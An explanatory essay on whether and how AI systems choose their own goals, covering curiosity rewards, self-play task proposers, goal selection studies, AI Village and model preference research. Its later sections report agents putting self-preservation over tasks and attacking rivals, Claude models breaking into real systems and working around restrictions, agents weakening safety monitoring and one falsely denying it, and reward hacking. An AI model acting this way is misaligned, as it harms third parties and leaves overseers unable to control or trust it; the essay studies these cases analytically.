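The first proposed remedy, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), was to reward errors that shrink over time. The television's error stays at about 7.07, so watching it earns nothing. Researchers later applied the same idea to skills. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define learning progress on a goal *g* as the improvement that *k* more attempts would bring. Nobody can measure that in advance, so they use recent improvement as a stand-in:

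LP(*g*) = Pₜ₊ₖ(*g*) − Pₜ(*g*) ≈ Pₜ(*g*) − Pₜ₋ₖ(*g*)

Here Pₜ(*g*) is the probability that the agent succeeds at *g* at time *t*. Suppose a robot arm can practise three tasks:

| Task | Success rate before | Success rate now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a table that is bolted down | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Stack two blocks | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Press a button | 98% | 99% | 1 point |

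The arm practises stacking and will move on to something else once it stops improving. It doesn't practise with the table, where it can't make progress, or with the button, which it has nearly mastered.

Many systems use the size of the change and ignore its sign. If success at pressing the button fell from 90% to 60%, that would count as 30 points, and the arm would go back to practising the skill it was losing. This partly addresses catastrophic forgetting, provided the agent keeps testing its old skills.

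Luck can still look like learning progress. Suppose success at a task is a coin toss, and the arm measures its success rate over ten tries, then over another ten. The two rates will differ by 20 percentage points or more about half the time, which looks just like the progress in stacking. If only the size of the change counts, and not its direction, these false signs of progress never cancel out. More tries would make the measurement more reliable but leave less time for practice.

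*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 built-in rewards. Agents driven by these rewards explored without a task, and each built a world model. The researchers then trained a controller for each task inside that model, with no further practice in the environment. On 25 simulated movement tasks, many of the rewards led to results as good as training on the tasks themselves. In Craftax, a game about gathering materials and crafting tools, the best reward led to only 51% of the score of an agent trained on the game's own rewards.

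Rewards based on prediction did best overall, and plain prediction error did very well in Craftax, where many of the rewards for novelty or for control over what happens next did no better than random exploration. Neither test was built around a noisy television, so the results don't show that prediction error is safe to use everywhere. The low Craftax score is unsurprising, because making a stone pickaxe takes a long series of steps in the right order and curiosity gives an agent no particular reason to finish them.

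### Agents that pick a goal and score themselves

A curious agent goes wherever the reward is high, without necessarily having a goal in mind. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, reserve the word *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate and pursue goals of their own. In their framework a goal has two parts, a description and a test that measures success. For the robot arm, these might be "red block on blue block" and a check of where the two blocks are. The agent then repeats a loop:

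1. It looks at the situation and generates possible goals.
2. It judges which is worth trying, perhaps by learning progress, and picks one.
3. It attempts the goal.
4. It scores the attempt with its own test. It can also score the attempt against other goals. If the red block lands beside the blue one, the arm has failed to stack them but has learned how to put them side by side.
5. It updates its skills. A more advanced agent also updates its descriptions, its tests and its way of choosing goals.

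Colas and colleagues found only a few systems that learned all of this themselves. In most systems, people supplied the descriptions or the tests. Most agents could also choose only goals that resembled their past experiences, whereas children invent much stranger ones. IMAGINE was an exception because it recombined sentences it had learned. For example, an agent like this that had learned "grow the plant" and "grasp the lamp" could try to grow the lamp. Many invented goals will be impossible, as this one is, so an agent that invents goals especially needs a good way to decide which ones to drop.

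### Language models that write their own exercises

Language models can describe almost any goal in words, which removes one of these limits. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) trained one model to propose tasks and another to solve them. One of their test environments, AppWorld, simulates apps for things like to-do lists and shared expenses. The proposer explores the apps, states a task and then carries it out itself, while software saves the state of the apps at useful points along the way and at the end. Completing the task shows that it is possible, and the software can compare the solver's work with the saved states. A solver that fails but reaches some of the intermediate states gets partial credit.

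The largest part of the proposer's reward depends on *p*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

difficulty reward = 1 − |2*p* − 1|

The proposer receives a reward of 1 for a task that the solver completes half the time, 0.2 for one it completes 90% of the time, and nothing for one it always or never completes. The proposer also receives a small reward for dividing tasks into steps and for using more kinds of action.

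| Environment | Before training | After training on its own tasks | After training on human-written tasks | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (apps) | 25.2% | 59.7% | 62.7% | 69.2% |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 17.1% | 85.1% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| ScienceWorld (simple experiments) | 7.0% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

In AppWorld, the invented tasks were nearly as useful as those that people had spent five months producing. A model trained on both did best everywhere, so the invented tasks evidently taught something the human ones didn't. But Liu and colleagues point out that the software checks whether the solver completed a task, not whether the task was safe or appropriate. In a real payment app, an agent practising this way might send money to strangers because that task was moderately difficult.

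Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues went further in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), starting with two untrained networks. One writes short programs in a very simple programming language, and the other learns to predict their output one byte at a time. This is a form of open-ended search, a process meant to keep producing new problems indefinitely.

The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict. But adding random bytes easily makes a program unpredictable, which is the same problem as the noisy television. So they rewarded programs that would push the learner's weights further in the direction they had been moving. Apart from a scaling factor, the reward is each weight's recent change multiplied by the push the new program would give it, added up over all the weights, ignoring the sign of the total. If two weights have recently changed by 2 and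 1, a program that pushes them by 1 and 1 earns 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. A program that pushes them by 1 and −2 earns 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. Random bytes push the weights in no consistent direction, so they should earn little.

By round 512, the search had found programs that produce the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). Random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. As the two networks trained for longer, the learner also got better at predicting ordinary text, images and music, although it never trained on any. It could also learn to reverse a string of characters from examples in its context.

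This is about as close as anyone has come to a machine that starts with nothing. People still gave it a head start, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires, by choosing the network, the programming language and the reward, and by using some natural data to tune the settings. The networks had fewer than 25 million weights, so nobody knows whether the method works at the size of a useful language model. Cowsik and colleagues also accept that facts about a particular world can come only from that world, so no program would teach the learner which of the furniture maker's customers pay late.

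The name of an earlier system, *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is a little misleading by comparison. The system used no outside exercises, but it started with a language model pretrained on a great deal of human writing. The same model proposes and solves problems about short programs. Each problem leaves out the program, its input or its output, and the model has to work out the missing part from the other two. For example, if the program doubles a number and the input is 3, the model has to work out that the output is 6. Software runs the program to check the answer.

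The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. For any other problem, the reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, so one success in eight tries gives 0.875 and four in eight gives 0.5. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest problems that the solver can still occasionally get right, although Zhao and colleagues say it is highest for moderately difficult ones.

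A version with 7 billion weights improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics, which it had not practised. It averaged 50.4% overall, compared with 48.6% for the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. A different model trained this way occasionally wrote reasoning that worried the researchers, who called it an "uh-oh moment". This is a good reason to monitor such training, but it doesn't show that the model had adopted a new goal.

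### What happens without a reliable check

These systems don't need people to write exercises, but they do need a check on the tasks they write for themselves. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested seven versions of a program-writing setup much like Absolute Zero's. Removing the check that decides which proposed tasks enter the training data caused a collapse that the model couldn't recover from, whatever the reward. The same happened in a simpler artificial language, so quirks of ordinary code weren't the cause.

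*Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes later systems that get their answers in different ways. Agent0 trains on the answer that most of its own attempts agree on, but that answer can be wrong. SPICE takes questions and answers from documents, so it relies on human knowledge again.

A valid problem may also teach nothing new. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that questions that look varied can require the same reasoning, and that a proposer may return to old types of question after a few rounds. It reports that this kind of training often stops working after early gains.

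The problem is worse where software can't check the answer at all. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) says that proposers tend to choose tidy, familiar tasks there and neglect rarer, more demanding ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors. Without a success rate, the system also can't identify which tasks are too easy or too hard. Much office work has this problem. A model could invent a thousand exercises in writing a polite but firm reminder, but only customers' reactions would show which reminders were good.

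### Choosing among thousands of goals

MAGELLAN, Gaven and colleagues' system, chooses goals instead of inventing them. It uses a small language model in a text game called Little-Zoo, where the agent can pick up objects, grow plants and feed animals until they grow. To grow a lion, the agent first has to grow a plant and then an animal that eats plants. In the main experiment, the agent had 25,000 goals, of which about 20,000 were impossible and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore. An agent choosing at random would try one of those 25 about once in 1,000 attempts.

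Measuring progress on each goal separately would take far too many attempts. MAGELLAN instead learns to predict its chance of success from the wording of the goal, so success with one carnivore also raises its estimate for others. It compares its current prediction for each goal with an older one and picks goals with probability proportional to the difference. It also makes some choices at random, eventually a fifth of them, because a goal that showed no progress earlier may have become learnable. For the robot arm's three tasks, this rule would pick stacking about 83% of the time.

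After 500,000 attempts, the MAGELLAN agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category. No other method tested did this without human help. A simpler method learned faster when experts sorted the goals into groups, including one for all the impossible goals. So MAGELLAN partly replaces an expert's knowledge of which goals belong together, but people still supplied the list of goals and the test of success.

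Earlier open-ended systems invented new challenges. POET (2019) generated obstacle courses along with simulated walkers that learned to cross them. In Voyager (2023), a language model proposed one task after another for an agent in the game *Minecraft*, but Voyager's designers supplied the overall aim of discovering as many different things as possible.

### Who chose the rule for choosing

All of these systems choose what to practise by a rule they did not choose. Cowsik and colleagues say they picked their reward after trying several on a small scale. In robotics, *From Language to Drives* (2026) reports that most curious robots also get their highest-level purposes from a designer. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen agents on a simulated island without a task, but still gave each one a file that described it as curious and easily bored.

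| System | What the machine chooses | What people chose | Grade of goal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and colleagues' agents | Where to explore | 24 versions of the reward | Invented practice, without explicit goals |
| Explorer-Zero | Tasks and the steps within them | The apps, the checks and the preference for 50% success | Subgoals and invented practice |
| Zero-data self-play | Programs to learn from | The programming language and the reward | Invented practice |
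| Absolute Zero | Coding problems | The kinds of problem and the reward | Invented practice |
| MAGELLAN | Which goal to practise next | The list of goals and the use of learning progress | Invented practice, from a fixed list |
| Voyager | The next task in *Minecraft* | The overall aim | Subgoals and invented practice |

None of the systems chooses its own final goals. Sutton's proposed OaK agent wouldn't either, because the problems it sets itself all serve a reward that its builder picks. The systems also don't have to infer anyone's goals, because nobody in these experiments has an unstated wish.

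Some people think that no machine could ever do better, for the following reason:

1. A machine that chooses a goal does so by some rule.
2. Either somebody gave it that rule or it chose the rule itself.
3. If it chose the rule, it used another rule to do so, and the same question arises about that one.
4. Somebody built the machine, so the chain can't go back forever. It ends with a rule that the machine didn't choose.
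5. So the machine's goals are really somebody else's.

Automating the designers' work doesn't avoid this. If Cowsik and colleagues had let software search for the best reward, the software would have needed a way to compare rewards, such as how well the resulting network predicts ordinary text. People would have chosen that measure instead of the reward.

The first four steps seem right, but they also apply to people. Babies don't choose to enjoy sugar or want company. Colas and colleagues note that even the human drive to learn new skills came from evolution, which favoured whatever led to more offspring. If the fifth step followed from the others, no human would have goals of their own either.

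A machine's goals could be its own even though its designer, unlike evolution, had a purpose in mind. Suppose a couple bring up their daughter to love music because they want a musician in the family. Her love of music is still hers. What she can do about it later matters more than her parents' purpose, for instance whether she can get tired of the violin and sell it.

The objection still holds in a more limited form. People can reject what evolution favoured, as many do when they decide not to have children, but MAGELLAN can't decide that learning faster is a waste of time. This limit of today's systems doesn't rule out building a machine that can revise its goals.

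Whether a machine sets its own goals also depends on what we count as part of the machine. Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, begins each round by setting how much weight to give curiosity and the score. Its designers treated the part that does this as separate from the agent. Colas and colleagues point out that if we count it as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic without any change to its code. By the same reasoning, if we counted the engineers as part of the machine, the combination would choose its own final goals. It is more useful to ask what the system can change once its engineers have stopped working on it.

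### What a machine that revised its own rule would need

First, the machine would need to be able to change the rule that defines its goals. This is technically possible, since Fan and colleagues' model edited its own weights, although people had told it what to improve. To count as a new goal, the change would also have to last beyond the context window.

The machine would then need a reason to change the rule, since a random fault in its memory could also give it new goals without the machine choosing them. That reason can come from its other goals, with no master rule above them all. The clerk at the furniture maker might value security, her friends and being useful. If she finds that her job gives her only security, she may decide that security matters less than she thought. Ten years later, a friend's bankruptcy could change her mind again. She judges each goal by the others, and over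 a lifetime all of them may change. A machine with several goals could in principle do the same, even though people gave it the first set.

Bostrom's argument that agents have good reason to keep their goals applies most strongly to a machine with only one goal. Every system in the table optimizes a single number, even when that number is the sum of several things. To revise its goals as the clerk does, a machine would probably need several goals that can conflict and no fixed formula for trading them off. It would also need to encounter things worth caring about that its designers hadn't listed, perhaps through conversation.

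The published systems described here don't do this, and Oh's tutorial still lists autonomous goal formation among the major open challenges. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) calls the built-in curiosity of today's agents an "approximate, synthetic version" of motivation. It says that human motivation includes being interested in a task for its own sake, or changing the task to make it more enjoyable. It also warns that an agent with real motivation might enjoy useless tasks and escape human control. Researchers have worked much more on how machines choose exercises than on machines that could decide to stop doing them, perhaps partly because of a lack of commercial demand for machines that could stop.

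## What today's models do when the choice of goal is theirs

Unlike a machine that practises on exercises it invents, an ordinary language model has no built-in rule for choosing its tasks, so its behaviour is harder to predict when researchers tell it to do whatever it likes. Some models start a project, some write about their own nature, and many just read the files they find.

A model that picks something to do doesn't necessarily have a final goal. Suppose the clerk at the furniture maker says she cares about nursing. We would find this easier to believe if she told her mother and her careers adviser the same thing, gave up her evenings for a course, and turned down a job in a hospital's accounts office that was just as secure and useful as nursing.

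A model's final goal should persist across differently worded prompts. The model should be willing to give up something for it, such as success at an assigned task, and shouldn't swap it for another goal simply because someone suggests one. A program stuck in a loop could pass all three tests, so it also matters whether the model tries another way to reach the goal when the first one fails.

### Six potions to choose from

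The most careful comparison with people is *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026). In its game, the player picks one of six potions on each turn and tries to brew it by choosing ingredients in the right order. Some potions take two of four ingredients, which allows 4 × 3 = 12 possible recipes, and others take all four, which allows 24. The flask fills only if the recipe is right. Some potions share hidden parts of their recipes, so learning one can help with another.

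After a short practice, players had 144 turns on which they could pick any potion, and then took a surprise test on all six. The 175 human players got no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so any effort they made to learn them was largely their own idea. Five models played a text version 50 times each, with the record of earlier turns in their context windows. One of them, Centaur, had extra training on psychology experiments to make it behave like people.

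The researchers measured the variety of each player's choices by their entropy:

entropy = −(sum of *p* × ln *p* over the six potions)

Here *p* is the share of turns on which the player picked a given potion. Entropy is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and ln 6, or about 1.79, for one who picks all six equally often. The last column below converts the average entropy into the number of equally popular potions that would produce it.

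| Player | Success in free play | Success in the surprise test | Picked the same potion again | Variety of potions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 1.2 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 4.1 |

GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and kept brewing it. Its median test score was 17%, the score for knowing one of the six recipes and getting the rest wrong. People gradually learned more recipes and then tended to rehearse them in turn. They also differed a lot from one another, while runs of the same model were mostly alike. In every run, Claude's favourite was the first potion on the list, which it usually failed to brew.

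Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen as reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known way to get positive feedback. That seems a little harsh, because the instructions explained how to brew potions but never asked the player to learn all the recipes. If a model took the goal to be a full flask, it had found an excellent way to achieve it. A person in the same position gets bored or curious and tries another potion.

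Prompting changed the models' behavior less than one might expect. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-5 succeeded on 99% of its free turns and picked the same potion again 98% of the time. Telling models they were university students earning course credit made little difference. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played through a web page like the one people had used, and it too kept repeating its choices, often whether or not they worked.

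Unlike the other models, Gemini explored about as much as people did and learned nearly every recipe, so the others' narrow behaviour isn't inevitable for a language model.

In a second game, players filled nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. Changing animals meant losing a half-full net, but it was often worthwhile because the offers kept changing. People tend to persist too long in this game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed animals in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. It kept its choice despite better offers and filled fewer nets as a result, but it was probably just stuck.

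### Agents with no task

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) gave agents no goals, whereas the potion game supplies a list. Each of six models had three runs of ten cycles, with a memory that carried over between cycles and a way to message a human operator. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 worked on projects in all six of their runs. One o3 agent read about ant colonies, invented an algorithm in which a "negative pheromone" marks dangerous routes, wrote a program to test it, and looked for mistakes in its own code. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in all three of its runs, especially to questions about its own identity. A Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong, and designed a better experiment.

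The choice was less free than it looks, because the system prompt described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to "proactively choose what to explore". Szeider thinks training on human writing is the most plausible explanation for the behaviour. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to keep running after its session ended.

Models did much less in a larger study with plainer instructions. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gave ten models, many of them small or old, the files of an imaginary public office, such as a hospital planning its wards. The files contained problems that a helpful worker could fix. Given prompts such as "Do what you want", the models read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. In 80.3% of runs they wrote no file before reaching the turn or time limit.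 When the prompt asked for a short summary, they produced something 86% of the time.

In about a third of the open-ended runs, a model wrote that it needed an instruction. The software gave it no way to request one from a person, which explains some of the inactivity.

Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both studies. In Szeider's three runs it investigated its own thinking and experience. In the imaginary offices it did not take up that subject. It produced something in about a third of runs, typically a single summary, and then stopped. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the set-up, including the prompt.

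Survival is a more worrying candidate for a goal of the model's own. *OpenLife* (Masumori, 2026) describes an earlier simulation by Masumori and Ikegami in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes put self-preservation ahead of their assigned tasks, and even attacked competitors. The agents certainly gave something up to survive. But they may have done so because an agent has to survive to do almost anything else, or because models are trained on countless stories in which characters fight for their lives. To rule out these explanations, researchers would have to test whether the agents still fought when survival served no other purpose and the prompt didn't resemble a survival story.

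### Free weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village, which the research group AI Digest has run since April 2025, gives agents much more time. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat. The organisers usually assign a goal, such as raising money for charity, but every few weeks they let the agents choose their own. The project has grown from four agents to 27, according to Kozobarich in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

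The agents have chosen very different things. In one free week, described in AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*, Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048. Later choices included generative art and a bot for NASA pictures, as AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reports. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 arrived and wrote 52 essays within days, many about how agents work together, while other agents built a timeline of the Village's history. (A Claude model wrote AI Digest's summaries of these weeks, so they may contain mistakes.)

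The organisers' messages explain some of this activity. According to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026), the organisers urged agents in February "not to sleep, wait, or monitor". They also encouraged the agents to pick something new after organising park cleanups, but Claude Opus 4.6 made a toolkit for organising community cleanups.

AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) describes a December episode that is a good test of whether a model keeps a goal it has chosen. Two Gemini models began their free week by cataloguing supposed computer faults in an "Atlas of Friction". An organiser explained that most of the faults were the models' own mistakes. One model responded that it must "pivot immediately", and both dropped the project. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a guide with laws such as "The environment is stable. We are clumsy." It was still classifying things, but one message from a person had been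 enough to change its goal.

The best counterevidence comes from weeks when the agents had an assigned goal. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that GPT-5 and o3 neglected assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. Nobody had asked for this work, it kept them from achieving the assigned goals, and they continued it even when given new ones.

Still, the spreadsheets may have begun as subgoals and grown beyond what the task needed. Kozobarich describes the agents planning a scavenger hunt for humans. The locations seemed to require data, the data seemed to require a dashboard, and o3 was soon drawing a flowchart for an impossible worldwide project. Akinrele and colleagues list keeping a goal over long interactions as a weakness of current agents, so o3 may have lost track of its assignment rather than cared about spreadsheets. The Village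 also runs only one copy of each model, and that copy's memory file can turn an early accident into a lasting habit. If fresh copies of o3 with empty memories kept returning to spreadsheets after someone else had finished the useful ones, that would be much stronger evidence that o3 cares about them.

### Models talking to each other

Researchers can also remove the task by connecting two copies of a model and letting them talk. In 2025 Anthropic found that conversations between two Claudes often drifted into gratitude, spirals and silence. *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, compares this to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, quoted in Nautilus, says the company did not intentionally train the model to do this. The same drift also occurred within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests that gave models specific tasks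 or roles.

*The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains this by a slight bias that grows because each reply builds on the last. Suppose 1% of a conversation is about spiritual matters, and each reply multiplies that share by 1.1. After 42 replies, the share would be about 55% (1% × 1.1⁴²). Nobody would notice the bias in an ordinary short chat.

Other models besides Claude do this too. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached the spiritual phases in the first half of a conversation and stayed there. Some models end up elsewhere. For example, *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes one conversation that turned into a farewell ceremony the models couldn't stop. The end states were roughly the same under five different opening prompts, though all five amounted to "talk about anything".

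Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, used more varied prompts. They had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, and found that when a model debated itself, the conversation's end state depended on the model rather than the topic. This is good evidence of a persistent tendency, but a model can tend toward an end state without having it as a goal. A model that was trying to reach its preferred end state should steer back when its partner pulls the conversation elsewhere, but when two different models debated, the conversation usually ended somewhere between their separate end states.

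Training also changes what models end up talking about. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, in about 72% of conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 talked most about performativity, roughly whether it was only putting on a show, and Haiku 4.5 mostly talked about the conversation itself.

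### Whether models have stable preferences

A model might have lasting preferences that it rarely acts on when left alone. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They then tried to give every outcome a score, called its utility, that would predict the choices. In this kind of model, a system picks outcome *i* over outcome *j* when

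θᵢ + εᵢ > θⱼ + εⱼ

where θ is an outcome's score and ε is random noise, drawn afresh for each choice. The scores fitted well, and fitted larger models better. Some of the preferences were disturbing, including cases in which models valued themselves above humans. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had already emerged in AIs.

Later work questions whether one list of scores is enough to describe a model's preferences. If a model chose from a single ranking with some noise, and picked tea over coffee 70% of the time and coffee over juice 60%, it would pick tea over juice at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds structured violations of this rule and argues that models behave more as if they had several rankings.

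In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences stayed consistent when an option was reworded to make it more or less attractive. For example, a model that prefers a drug that eases a disease to a new concert hall should also prefer a drug that cures the disease. They wrote a series of seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A series passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions, so larger models were not always more coherent.

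This test is strict because one small dip fails the whole series, so a model could get most steps right and still look incoherent. If each of the six steps had an independent 8.5% chance of going the wrong way, only about 59% of series would pass (0.915⁶ ≈ 0.59).

Models may also be bad at questions about preferences, whether the preferences are their own or someone else's. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what a person would pay for various things, and no single set of utilities reproduced the answers.

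The most useful replication tests whether the preferences affect anything else. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the earlier result with seven newer models. The fitted scores correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. The researchers then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

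Judges who didn't know which outcome each piece of work was for preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work written after a plain appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons with work written without one, so the models had room to improve. So a model may consistently say it would rather save people in one country than another, yet make no extra effort to do so.

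That doesn't prove the preferences are empty. Post-training may have taught models to work carefully whatever the cause, as a good translator does whichever charity gets the fee. The models did write *worse* entries when winning would fund a plainly harmful cause, and those entries beat entries for no named cause 40.5% of the time. This aversion affected the models' work, but it probably came from the developers, since the researchers had chosen causes that developers probably train models to oppose.

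### When agents went too far in 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour in these cases.

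The models' assigned goal in the tests was to break into systems, and they pursued it in places where it did harm. Their behavior can be explained without assuming they had another goal. In October, Anthropic also reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most of those cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which again looks like too much persistence with a given task.

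OpenAI's disclosures are harder to interpret. Fortune reported that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. ABC News then described two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents later falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

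If the agents weakened the monitoring only because it was in the way, they chose a bad subgoal. If they preferred less oversight for its own sake, we would expect them to weaken monitoring across unrelated assignments, even when this doesn't help with the task. Two cases are too few to tell. The false denial is worrying but doesn't settle the question, because Tekofsky reports that Village agents often made false claims without any sign of intending to deceive. A search of 109,000 summaries of their reasoning found 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did.

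### How the findings measure up

| Finding | Persists across prompts? | Costs the system something? | Resists substitution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 brewing one potion | Yes, as a habit of repeating | Little, since nobody had mentioned a test | Not tested |
| Projects and philosophy without a task | Not for Claude Sonnet 4 | No | Not tested |
| The Village's "Atlas of Friction" | Not tested | Some time | No |
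| Spreadsheets in the Village | Across several assignments, but in one copy of each model | Yes, the assigned goal | Partly |
| Spiritual conversations | Yes, in several models | Perhaps, when the model had a task | Probably not, since a different partner shifts the ending |
| Stated preferences between outcomes | Partly | Not in the writing tasks | Not tested |
| Break-ins and weakened monitoring | Unclear | Unclear | Not tested |

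The spreadsheets are the closest example of a model adopting its own goal. Tekofsky reports that the later GPT-5.2 has not shown o3's habit of abandoning assigned goals. Most of the other experiments also used small models or models from 2025, so they provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Doing what someone asks may be a better candidate for a lasting goal than anything in the table. Models with nothing to do often write that they need an instruction, and the Gemini agents dropped their project when a person corrected them. A plain request for effort improved the models' writing, but their favourite outcomes did not. In Anthropic's incidents, models kept pursuing an assigned task when they should have stopped. But developers train models to follow instructions, so the models didn't choose this goal either.
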